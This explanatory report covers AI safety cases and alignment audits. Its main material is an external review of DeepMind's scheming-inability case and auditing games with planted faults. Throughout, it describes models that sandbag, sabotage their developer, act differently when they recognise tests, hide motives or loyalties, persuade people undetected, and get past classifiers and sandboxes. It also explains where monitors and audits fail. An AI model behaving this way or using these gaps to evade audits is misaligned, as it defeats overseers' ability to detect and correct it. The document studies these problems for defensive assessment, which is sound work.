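Finally, the system must behave in tests as it does in use, and it may not if it can tell when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9 per cent of those from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of those from real conversations. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Such a model would produce a clean record as reliably as a safe one, so the assessor's estimate should stay at 1 per cent after 10,000 clean runs, or even 10 million. To lower it, the assessor needs evidence that would differ between the two kinds of model, such as results from tests that the model cannot tell from real use.

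## How can a reviewer find what the authors of a safety case missed?

Statistics can bound how often a known kind of failure occurs, but finding an unknown kind takes a person who doubts the argument and knows which parts to challenge. Safety engineers have methods for this, and one of the most developed is Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in 2020. Six outside reviewers applied it to a Google DeepMind safety case and published the results in April 2026. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), describes each step in enough detail to show what such a review can find and how much work it takes.

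DeepMind's case, which Phuong and colleagues published in May 2025, is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. DeepMind claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm this way. It argues that a misaligned model would need two abilities to do so: the stealth of a top human, and basic situational awareness, meaning that the model knows what it is and where it is running and can use that knowledge. DeepMind then uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, which is enough if severe harm really requires both.

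The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its top-level claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The team concluded that the method worked well, but it was not disinterested, because Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, co-invented the method.

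### Fixing the claim and the system

Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds of step in an argument. An author can make a vague claim precise, replace one claim with another, split a claim into parts, calculate a result, or bring in evidence. The smaller claims should together guarantee the larger one. If they don't, the reviewer can identify exactly which step has the gap. To check a step, the reviewer has to know what the claim means and which system it covers.

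The reviewers had trouble with this from the start. DeepMind claims in its diagram that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The paper's text mostly discusses harm through scheming, which is much narrower, and the abstract uses the weaker wording "almost certainly incapable". DeepMind also didn't define severe harm, and had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold, a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties.

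The setting was just as unclear. DeepMind wrote that the case covers "internal deployment", which might mean deployment to DeepMind's own staff or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including the teams behind Search, Android and Chrome. An assessor would want far stronger evidence of safety if the case covered all of Google.

DeepMind had not published a model of the whole system either, so the reviewers drew one with 11 components. It includes the people who assign and approve work, the software that assembles prompts and stores memory, the language model, and the tools, monitors and logs around it. By their account, DeepMind's tests covered only the language model, but the other components can supply some of what the model lacks. A prompt may state where the model is running, so the model doesn't have to work that out. Software that chains together many harmless-looking actions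 may provide some of the stealth.

### Tracing routes to harm independently

The reviewers recommend that outsiders work out their own list of ways the system could cause harm before studying the developer's, and that each person work alone before the group discusses the results. Otherwise, everyone tends to start from the same list.

They examined four routes to severe harm in detail. A misaligned model could weaken Google's safety tools during routine coding work, leaving gaps for a more capable successor to exploit. Staff could delegate so much to well-behaved models that nobody understood the company's systems any more. A misaligned model could attack directly, or an employee could give a model too much access by mistake. Overreliance and excessive access can lead to severe harm even if the model has neither stealth nor situational awareness, so those two routes would remain open even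 if DeepMind's tests for these abilities were entirely accurate.

The reviewers described a scenario in which a safety researcher tests an agent in a badly configured sandbox with powerful credentials and open internet access. They also warned that copies of a model might communicate and combine their permissions. Both warnings resemble the incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026. The reviewers hadn't predicted those incidents, since they were writing about another company, listed many other possibilities, and rated the sandbox scenario only moderately plausible. Still, with almost no inside access, they had described the general form of two failures that surprised the companies involved.

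What brainstorming finds depends heavily on who takes part. A hazard-analysis method called STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) makes the search more systematic. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with instructions going one way and feedback the other. For every instruction, the analyst asks what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it was unsafe, gave it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or too late. The analyst then works out why a controller might do that, for instance because of an outdated belief about the system. These failures can happen without any component breaking, as in the June 2026 alert at OpenAI that Axios reported. The monitoring tool worked and the staff on call got the message, but nobody gave the instruction to stop.

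In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published sketch of an AI control safety case, which argues that safeguards would contain a model even if it tried to cause harm. He found that STPA could identify causes of hazards that less structured analysis may miss. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA to cover the development of AI systems as well as their operation. The method's weakness is that it relies on a diagram of the system, so an analyst can't ask about messages between agents if nobody knows the agents can send them.

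### Listing the defeaters

The reviewer next goes through the argument one claim at a time and writes down every reason it might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a conclusion is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. If a model escapes from a sandbox, that rebuts the claim that it can't. If the testers gave the model poor tools, that undercuts the claim, because the model might be able to escape with better ones.

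Two reviewers each took a branch of DeepMind's argument and then criticised each other's work. Their published list contains 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already raised itself but not resolved. For example, DeepMind had noted that a model might act too fast for human overseers or deliberately do badly on tests (sandbagging), and that commercial pressure might weaken oversight.

Several of the new defeaters challenge the premise that severe harm takes both stealth and situational awareness. A model with only stealth could get the information it needs from its prompt, and a model with only situational awareness could persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both abilities, instead of at least one. This would be safer, but a single good score on either set of tests could then invalidate the case.

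The most concrete challenge was to the premise about stealth. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those employees. It described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the comparison. They went looking for cases where ordinary oversight had failed:

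- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The estimated losses were $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

Nobody at either company needed exceptional stealth. A change went through a privileged system and the ordinary checks didn't stop it.

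The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample to the claim as DeepMind worded it, that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". Knight Capital is a weaker one, since its loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, and DeepMind was mainly worried about deliberate sabotage. To cause a CrowdStrike-sized outage deliberately, a model would have to make its update look ordinary, which takes some stealth, though probably far less than a top human has. DeepMind could repair the argument by lowering the stealth threshold, but it would then have to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks even modest stealth, which is much harder than showing that it is worse than the best humans.

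### Weighing the test results

A model's failure on a test supports the claim that it lacks a dangerous capability only if a model with that capability would probably have passed. Assurance 2.0 uses measures from confirmation theory to compare how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. One of these, from I. J. Good, defines the weight of evidence E for claim C as the logarithm of the ratio P(E | C) / P(E | not-C).

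Suppose a model without dangerous stealth would fail a certain test 95 per cent of the time, and a model with dangerous stealth would fail it 5 per cent of the time. Failure is then 19 times as likely from a model without the ability, so a reviewer who started at even odds and saw the model fail should be 95 per cent sure that it lacks the ability. Now suppose a dangerous model would fail 60 per cent of the time, because the test is narrow or the model might fail on purpose. Failure is then only about 1.6 times as likely from a model without the ability, and the reviewer should be only 61 per cent sure. Nine near-copies of this weak test add very little evidence, but a reviewer who treated them as independent would be 98 per cent sure after the model failed all nine.

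The DeepMind reviewers published verbal grades instead of numbers like these, because the probabilities would be highly subjective and the tests overlap. They found "moderate" support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tests, but only "weak" support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. The grades for situational awareness were the same.

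The reviewers counted about three distinct tests among the 11 for situational awareness, because nine of them required the model to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. They also noted that a model might fail these tests because it gives up easily or uses tools badly, even if it understands its situation. Most of the tests took place in a single session, but a deployed model with a memory could learn about its surroundings over many sessions.

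The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other, it had to get prohibited content past a classifier. In a decision sabotage test, models swayed people's choices 35 to 56 per cent of the time without being detected. The reviewers counted this as weak evidence against the claim, although the test measures persuasion more than stealth.

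The two people who did the weighing found it useful for examining the evidence from different angles, but said the results weren't directly useful. With only two graders, there is also little to show that another team would have chosen the same words.

### Building counter-cases and stating residual doubt

A developer can easily explain away doubts one at a time. A counter-case makes this harder by combining related doubts into a structured argument against the safety case. The reviewers wrote three counter-cases to show that DeepMind hadn't justified its claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm. They weren't trying to prove that the model would cause such harm.

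In the counter-case about testing, the reviewers objected that DeepMind offered no argument to rule out sandbagging. They added that its behavioural tests can't distinguish a model that lacks situational awareness from one that has it and chooses not to act on it, and that tests of stealth go out of date, because a model that became stealthy enough would beat them. The reviewers made six such arguments and considered any one of them, if strong enough, sufficient to undermine the claim.

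Another counter-case is about human oversight. DeepMind hadn't said who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene, or who can shut the model down. AI systems produce more than people can check, and many copies of one model may make the same mistake at once. People also get tired of alerts and learn to trust whatever usually works. If models help to write the monitoring software, a misaligned one could attack the oversight.

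The remaining counter-case is that testing a product is never enough for a system that could cause severe harm. Without controls on changes, test results for one version are weak evidence about the next. A model in internal use might be able to tamper with the software that tests it. Commercial pressure could override safety concerns, and the people running the tests might lack the right skills. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices all require checks on the organisation as well as the product.

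In a finished Assurance 2.0 case, the author has either refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual risk. DeepMind said that its own defeaters were important but that the case should hold in the near future. It didn't estimate the risk those defeaters left or explain why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers did not try to calculate confidence in the top-level claim, since a number has little value while the argument has known gaps.

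*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) shows how these doubts can change a safety case. Its example case starts with DeepMind's argument and defeaters, then adds more defeaters from a brainstorm. The authors judged that many of the defeaters would be fatal to a case based only on inability. They relied mainly on control measures and saw strong reasons to remove the inability branch, although some defeaters remain open. Their approach relies more on safeguards such as sandboxes, which OpenAI's agents got past in July 2026.

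### Whether the standard was fair

The reviewers also praised DeepMind's evaluations as thoughtful and commended the company for open-sourcing them. They wrote that the safety case was unusually explicit about its structure and possible defeaters, compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. That openness made the review possible, but it also made the case easier to criticise than a vaguer document would have been.

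The reviewers couldn't tell whether the safety case was meant to support a deployment decision or was research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, which suggests that it informed the release decision. DeepMind's safety framework, published later, describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory, which suggests that the case was research. The reviewers chose to apply the standard for a case that supports a deployment decision.

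This choice explains many of the reviewers' complaints. Few people would expect a research paper about new tests to include numerical risk targets or a full record of hazards. DeepMind may also have had internal documents that the reviewers never saw. The reviewers' findings are strong evidence that the published argument can't support a release decision by itself, but they don't show that DeepMind made a bad decision. The reviewers describe the gaps as typical of the field, and they worry that published criticism could discourage developers from sharing safety cases at all.

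### Does writing a safety case encourage confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases for years, mainly because people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) connects this problem to the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, wrote that the safety case "missed the key dangers" and was essentially a paperwork exercise.

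Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have found it "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce a safety case without confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some other criticisms of safety cases but call this one credible.

Reviewers may pick up the bias too. In a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant described Leveson's worry that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence. Ladkin (2014) asked why, in that case, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs aren't badly affected by it. Those engineers, however, can check designs against detailed standards that the applicant didn't write, while a safety-case reviewer starts with an argument that the applicant chose.

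Leveson has also suggested that safety cases have a poor record. Wilkinson reviewed her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* during the debate that followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster. He quotes her as saying that some industries using them, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". This comparison is hard to interpret, since an industry may adopt safety cases because its work is dangerous. Habli and colleagues note that the question of effectiveness applies to all safety activities, not just safety cases.

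Supporters of Assurance 2.0 mostly accept the point about bias and try to design their method to counter it. Bloomfield and Rushby call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in assurance. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the remedy as an active search for defeaters, using counterclaims and counter-cases. Barrett and colleagues want developers to bring in outside "safety-case red-teamers" with the explicit goal of finding flaws. Leveson's own advice is similar, and the DeepMind reviewers credit her with the idea of trying to show that a system is unsafe.

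The review provides some evidence that this works, since it added 10 defeaters to the 10 that DeepMind had found. But DeepMind drew the same conclusion despite listing its own 10, which is a warning that finding defeaters may not be enough. Reviewers who set out to find faults can also be biased in the other direction, and would probably find some even in an adequate case. Without reviewing such a case for comparison, it is hard to know how strongly 20 defeaters count against this one.

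### The complaint from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice behind it. Their main complaint is that AI developers start the case too late. The author typically takes a finished model and argues that it did nothing dangerous in tests. In older industries, engineers start the case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

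Habli also co-wrote this critique. In an earlier paper with Alexander and Hawkins, he dismissed the complaint that engineers produce safety cases only at the end of development, but he and his new co-authors make much the same complaint about AI safety cases.

They also found errors in how AI researchers construct arguments. In their cyberattack template, Goemans and colleagues attach evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, without arguing why the evidence supports it. The DeepMind reviewers found the same mistake in DeepMind's case. Feakins and colleagues also object when AI researchers consider only catastrophic harms, and ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches billions of dollars.

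The engineers seem to disagree about "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous. Some AI researchers have proposed that a regulator should read one alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the UK's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But Assurance 2.0 includes counter-cases, which serve a very similar purpose, and the DeepMind reviewers recommend using them.

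Feakins and colleagues want developers to keep a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and what the developer has done about it. Someone would also have to take responsibility for any remaining risk. British regulators use the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that an owner should keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

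A shared hazard log might have helped OpenAI in July 2026, when the people leading the response didn't know what another team had already noticed. The proposal helps less with failures nobody has noticed. Aircraft engineers can usually explain why a design decision makes a certain failure less likely, but AI developers have much weaker grounds for saying which training decision will prevent deception. Even a complete record of training decisions would therefore leave a reviewer guessing about their effects.

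### Can a reviewer know that no defeater remains?

Assurance 2.0 aims for "indefeasible" confidence, which Bloomfield and Rushby define as confidence that "we cannot conceive of any new information that would change our judgments". In a shorter summary of the method, they require that no credible new information would do so. Both definitions depend on what the assessors can imagine or take seriously, so a careful team could meet either one and later learn that it was wrong.

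A reviewer can't find everything missing from a safety case, and Bloomfield and Rushby don't really claim otherwise. They recommend designing systems that can recover from "black swan" threats, which are true unknowns. They also want to know how much harm a bad deployment decision could do before anyone noticed. Indefeasibility makes more sense as a rule for when to stop looking. The review continues as long as somebody can raise a credible doubt that would change the verdict, and a developer who wants to stop earlier has to say which doubts it is accepting.

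How well that rule works depends on the people applying it. All six DeepMind reviewers first read the case alone, and together they noticed many of the problems they later developed in detail. Those with more experience of AI, evaluations and safety assurance spotted more. When the team went back to these early notes at the end, within three months, it found several significant points that it had lost track of and not followed up. One was that DeepMind treated scheming ability as something a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it in part.

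A review team can roughly estimate how many defeaters it has missed by having two people examine the same argument separately. Suppose one finds 12 defeaters, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defeaters, which suggests that the second reviewer's 10 are about half of the total, or 20. Together they have found 16, leaving about four. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all defeaters are equally easy to find. People with similar training overlook similar things, so the real number missing is probably higher. The DeepMind reviewers couldn't have used this method on their list, because they divided the branches between them and had already read DeepMind's own defeaters.

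Catalogues and AI tools can widen the search. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies doubts, or "defeaters", from published safety cases, although its authors haven't yet tested the classification with users. A catalogue of past doubts is least likely to help with a failure that has no precedent. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial cases, a 317-node case for a car's adaptive cruise control and a 506-node case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Automation is attractive for cases this large, but someone still has to decide which of the generated doubts are good. The researchers started by reviewing them manually and are now trying to automate the review as well.

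### Three months for one round

The DeepMind review took three months and covered only one round of criticism, with no revised case for the reviewers to check. The OpenAI models that Williams and colleagues studied came out every two to three months. A three-month review that began on the day of a release would often finish after the next model had come out.

DeepMind's case was out of date by the time the review appeared. It covered only the tested models and their immediate successors within four months. The reviewers published their findings about 11 months after the case came out, far too late to influence the decision the case might have supported.

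A review could be faster than the DeepMind team's, which included time spent producing a system model and a hazard analysis that the developer could have supplied. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early because of its unclear scope and asked for the missing documents before doing anything else. METR has had more contact with Anthropic when reviewing its risk reports. In principle, six people working full time could do four person-months of work in about three weeks, although the time needed for reading, arguing and waiting for answers doesn't fall in proportion to the number of people. Barrett and colleagues also suggest dealing first with the defeaters that matter most to the argument, are most likely to be right and take the least effort to resolve.

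Reviewers could save more time by checking only what had changed since the previous case. For this to work, the developer would have to say in advance which changes would invalidate the case, such as a new model version, additional tools or a wider group of users. The DeepMind reviewers ask for this. An inability case may not stay valid for long, though, because developers want their models to plan better and understand their surroundings, and these are among the abilities that DeepMind's argument assumes the model lacks.

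## How often do auditors find faults that were planted to test them?

The six DeepMind reviewers listed 20 defeaters, but nobody knows how many there were to find. Researchers avoid this problem by running auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another team looks for it without being told what it is. The organisers know the flaw, so they can count how often auditors find it. The detection rate measures how well those auditors do with the tools, access and time they have. Some games also include harmless models, to check whether auditors report flaws that aren't there.

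### Finding a hidden motive

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one of these games in 2025. Their model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, tried to do whatever it believed would score well with a reward model, the automated scorer that developers use in training. This gave it dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and auditors had to find the motive behind them. Three of the four human teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

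People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time, so Anthropic gave them the same task. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the motive in 13 per cent of attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so both figures may overstate its ability. A different agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

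### Catching a model that underperforms on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they did worse on certain tests than they could have. The other three were harmless, but some had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of the same size had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activations for signs of deception.

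The blue team classified one model out of five correctly. It was at least 90 per cent sure that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging, and it confidently judged one of the actual sandbaggers to be the only model fit to deploy.

The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. If a model's score jumps after training on a single correct answer, it may already have had the ability. This test exposed the sandbagger that the team had wanted to deploy, and made the team less suspicious of one harmless model. But the team also lowered its suspicion of the other sandbagger from 93 to 49 per cent, so it finished by judging two of the five models correctly. It had run out of time to try the test on the task where that model was underperforming, though later analysis suggested that the test would have worked.

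Taylor and colleagues warn that one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice game, are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

### Catching a saboteur that doesn't hide

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran an easier test at Anthropic, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but did not train them to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless models. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits identified all five correctly within two hours, using about 2,100 transcripts per model set from an automated auditing run.

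The automated agent's report and scores identified only one of the three saboteur models. The agent had almost always flagged sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but its summary and averages, which covered thousands of transcripts, obscured the evidence against the other two. An assessor who read only the summary would have missed two models that had openly stated their intention to sabotage Anthropic.

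### Comparing tools on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on a larger scale. It has 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, each time then making ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

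| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that got the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that wrote the opening words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| A tool that altered the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

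The three best techniques were no better than ordinary chat when the agent had to use them without a helper. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. The honesty tool did harm because it often made models report misalignment they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

These success rates are generous, since the agent had ten guesses and every model had a fault. They also vary greatly with how the models were made. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group most resembles future frontier models, so an assessor has no good reason to quote the higher figure.

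Auditors can do much worse when a fault appears only in narrow circumstances. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could only send prompts and read the answers never detected a planted loyalty, even when they knew what activated it. They did slightly better when they knew whom the model was loyal to, but an auditor looking for an unforeseen fault would not know that.

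### What access to data and internals adds

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that earlier successes in the hidden-motive game "crucially relied on training data access". The data included documents describing the biases the model was exploiting, so an auditor could more or less find the answer by searching for the right words.

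Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested agents without the data, giving some of them a new tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with this tool found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Agents without it found the motive in less than 3 per cent, even when they had other tools for reading the model's internals. The new tool sometimes invents details, so auditors need to check its findings in other ways. The lower rates without the data may be a better guide to real audits, because a fault that nobody planted may not come from any identifiable set of documents.

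Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training did better than agents that could search all the training data. Those with all the data tended to assume that the problem came from later training and searched there, but the revealing documents were in the first-stage data.

The evidence is mixed on whether access to a model's internals helps auditors. In AuditBench, tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about four points on the models that most strongly resisted confessing. The best tools did not need access to internals. In the AISI game, however, methods that relied only on prompts and answers largely failed, and training the models worked best.

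One likely reason is that the two games involved different kinds of fault. Many of the AuditBench behaviours show up in conversation when someone raises the right subject. A sandbagging model gives wrong answers like those of a weaker model, so its transcripts may contain nothing suspicious. An assessor therefore has more need to train the model when judging whether it lacks a capability than when looking for flattery. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that the promising methods require more access than developers often give outside evaluators.

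Training may also help reveal other faults. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers exposed hidden behaviours by briefly training models on a small, fixed set of examples, without knowing what triggered the behaviours. They haven't yet compared this method with other kinds of audit.

### Estimating what two teams missed

In a real audit, nobody knows the total number of faults, but two teams can estimate it from the overlap in their findings, just as two reviewers of a safety case can. If one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap:

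20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different faults, which leaves about five that both missed.

Software engineers use this method, known as capture-recapture, to decide when to stop inspecting. *Crowdtesting* (2018) describes a version in which testing stops once the estimated total equals the number of bugs already found. If the two lists have nothing in common, the formula would divide by zero. The *Crowdtesting* version then treats the combined number found as the total, though a complete lack of overlap suggests that many more bugs remain.

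Small changes in the overlap change the estimate a lot. It would be two missed faults if the teams had shared 12 faults instead of 10, and about ten if they had shared eight. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates. Most AI audits could not afford that many if each inspector were a separate team. As with Good-Turing estimation, the assessors also have to agree on what counts as the same fault.

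The estimate can be far too low if some faults are much easier to find than others. Suppose the 10 shared faults were so obvious that any competent team would notice them. Of the other faults, the first team found 10 and the second found five, with none in common. That lack of overlap suggests that many more faults remain hidden than the five originally estimated.

Shared blind spots also make the estimate too low. If the system has 20 more faults that neither team's methods can reveal, the teams' lists will be the same and the estimate will still be 30. The true total would be 50, and the teams would have missed 25. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a similar concern about using AI agents for safety research, where people and agents may overlook the same systematic errors and become confident in a wrong conclusion.

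Several copies of one AI auditor are a poor substitute for several teams. Four independent attempts, each with a 13 per cent chance of finding the hidden motive, would find it at least once about 43 per cent of the time. Anthropic pooled many agents and found it only 42 per cent of the time. The agents may have kept making the same mistakes, or the pooling may have discarded some correct answers.

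Using different methods can reduce this problem. In AuditBench, agents with Petri's transcripts identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, while agents that could only use chat did so in 17. For a hidden concern about animal welfare, the chat-only agents did better, identifying it in 60 runs compared with 37. Two teams that use different methods will find more between them, but their findings may overlap less, which can make the estimate too high.

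### What planted faults can't show

A detection rate from a game applies to a real audit only if natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, and there is little evidence on whether they are. Under that assumption, an assessor who finds 70 per cent of planted faults and then finds 14 natural ones could estimate that there were 20 natural faults in total and that six remain.

Planted faults may be easier to find than naturally occurring ones because researchers usually add them through a short burst of extra training, which can leave clear traces inside the model. Auditors also often know there is something to find. But researchers may train a model to resist discovery more directly than ordinary training would. Taylor and colleagues note that, unlike the models in their game, a model that reasons about its own sandbagging might reveal it in that reasoning. It might also adapt to the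 auditors' methods and be harder to catch.

Auditing games can measure how well auditors find faults they haven't been told about, but someone has to think of a fault before planting it, so the games can't measure how well auditors find faults that nobody has imagined. Most games also test one model at a time, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that auditors can find failures that arise when many agents work together.

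A company can do well in auditing games and still miss problems in real audits. In the games, Anthropic's auditor caught all three saboteurs, which were models trying to damage the company, but Anthropic's pre-release audits missed how reckless its models could become when narrowly pursuing a task.

### Could auditing games serve as an entry examination?

An accreditation body could require assessors to pass an auditing game before they issue certificates. Medical laboratories already take proficiency tests, in which they analyse samples whose contents the organiser knows. But nobody knows how closely a planted fault resembles a natural one, whereas a laboratory's test sample can closely resemble a patient's.

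The examination would need to include harmless models as well as faulty ones. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor rarely concluded that a harmless model had no goal when a prompt forbade models to deny having one. An assessor using that technique could score well on faulty models and still be useless to a developer whose model is sound.

It would also need many more models than most games have used. A team that classifies only 55 per cent of models correctly would still get five out of five right about one time in 20. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a team is right at least 90 per cent of the time, an examiner would need to see it classify 29 models in a row without a mistake. At the AISI blue team's pace, that would take about 1,400 person-hours. AI agents take fewer person-hours to examine, but a score for the agent alone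 would not measure the skill of the person who reads its results, and the outcome of Anthropic's game depended on that person.

The examiner would have to keep the models secret and replace them regularly. AuditBench is public, so it is useful for practice but not for an examination. AI auditors can also learn the answers from published papers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor partly because it didn't know about the original hidden-motive game.

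Examiners should report the access and time a team had when it passed, because a team that passes with training data and permission to train the model hasn't shown that it can find the same faults through a chat window. The examination would be most useful for excluding weak assessors. A team that can't catch an unconcealed saboteur shouldn't certify a frontier model, but teams that pass may still miss faults that no examiner thought to plant.

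## How does an adviser who reviews differ from a gatekeeper who approves?

An adviser who finds a serious fault can only report it and leave the decision to the developer, whereas a gatekeeper can refuse to let the system go ahead. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case were advisers, so DeepMind could have kept Gemini 2.5 Pro in use even if they had reported serious faults.

The difference between reviewing and approving is easy to lose sight of once several people have signed the same document, as happened with the safety case for the Nimrod, the British military aircraft lost in 2006. American regulators made a different mistake with the Boeing 737 MAX. They had the power to refuse approval, but the people using it did not fully understand what they were approving.

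### What each signature means

The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP12* (2007) sets out a procedure for signing a safety case report, which summarises a safety case at one point in time. The procedure distinguishes the people involved by what they check and what they can stop.

| Role | What this person does | What the signature means | Can this person stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Writes the report, as a member of the project team or a contractor | "I wrote this" | No |
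| Technical experts and others with a stake | Compare the report with what they know | "Agree": it fairly represents the situation, as far as I know | No |
| Independent safety auditor | Checks whether the team followed the right process | The process was sound | No |
| Independent safety assessor | Checks whether the results are reasonable | The results are believable | No |
| Authorising official | Decides whether the project has done its duty | "Authorise": the report may go out, and I accept responsibility | Yes, by not signing |
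| Regulator | Compares the report with the regulations | "Approve": the activity may go ahead | Yes |

MOD also has safety authorities that can "endorse" a report, which means it meets policy and good practice, but they cannot stop an activity. MOD calls the power to do so a "red card", and a body without one, whatever its title, is not a regulator.

The auditor and the assessor can reach opposite verdicts on the same project. An auditor might confirm that the team held every planned hazard meeting and that qualified people attended, while an assessor might find that the meetings came to the wrong conclusion. Audits are easier to carry out, and some industries have relied on them too much. After the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London, a former railway inspector told the public inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.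 Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod inquiry, repeated that criticism in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers.

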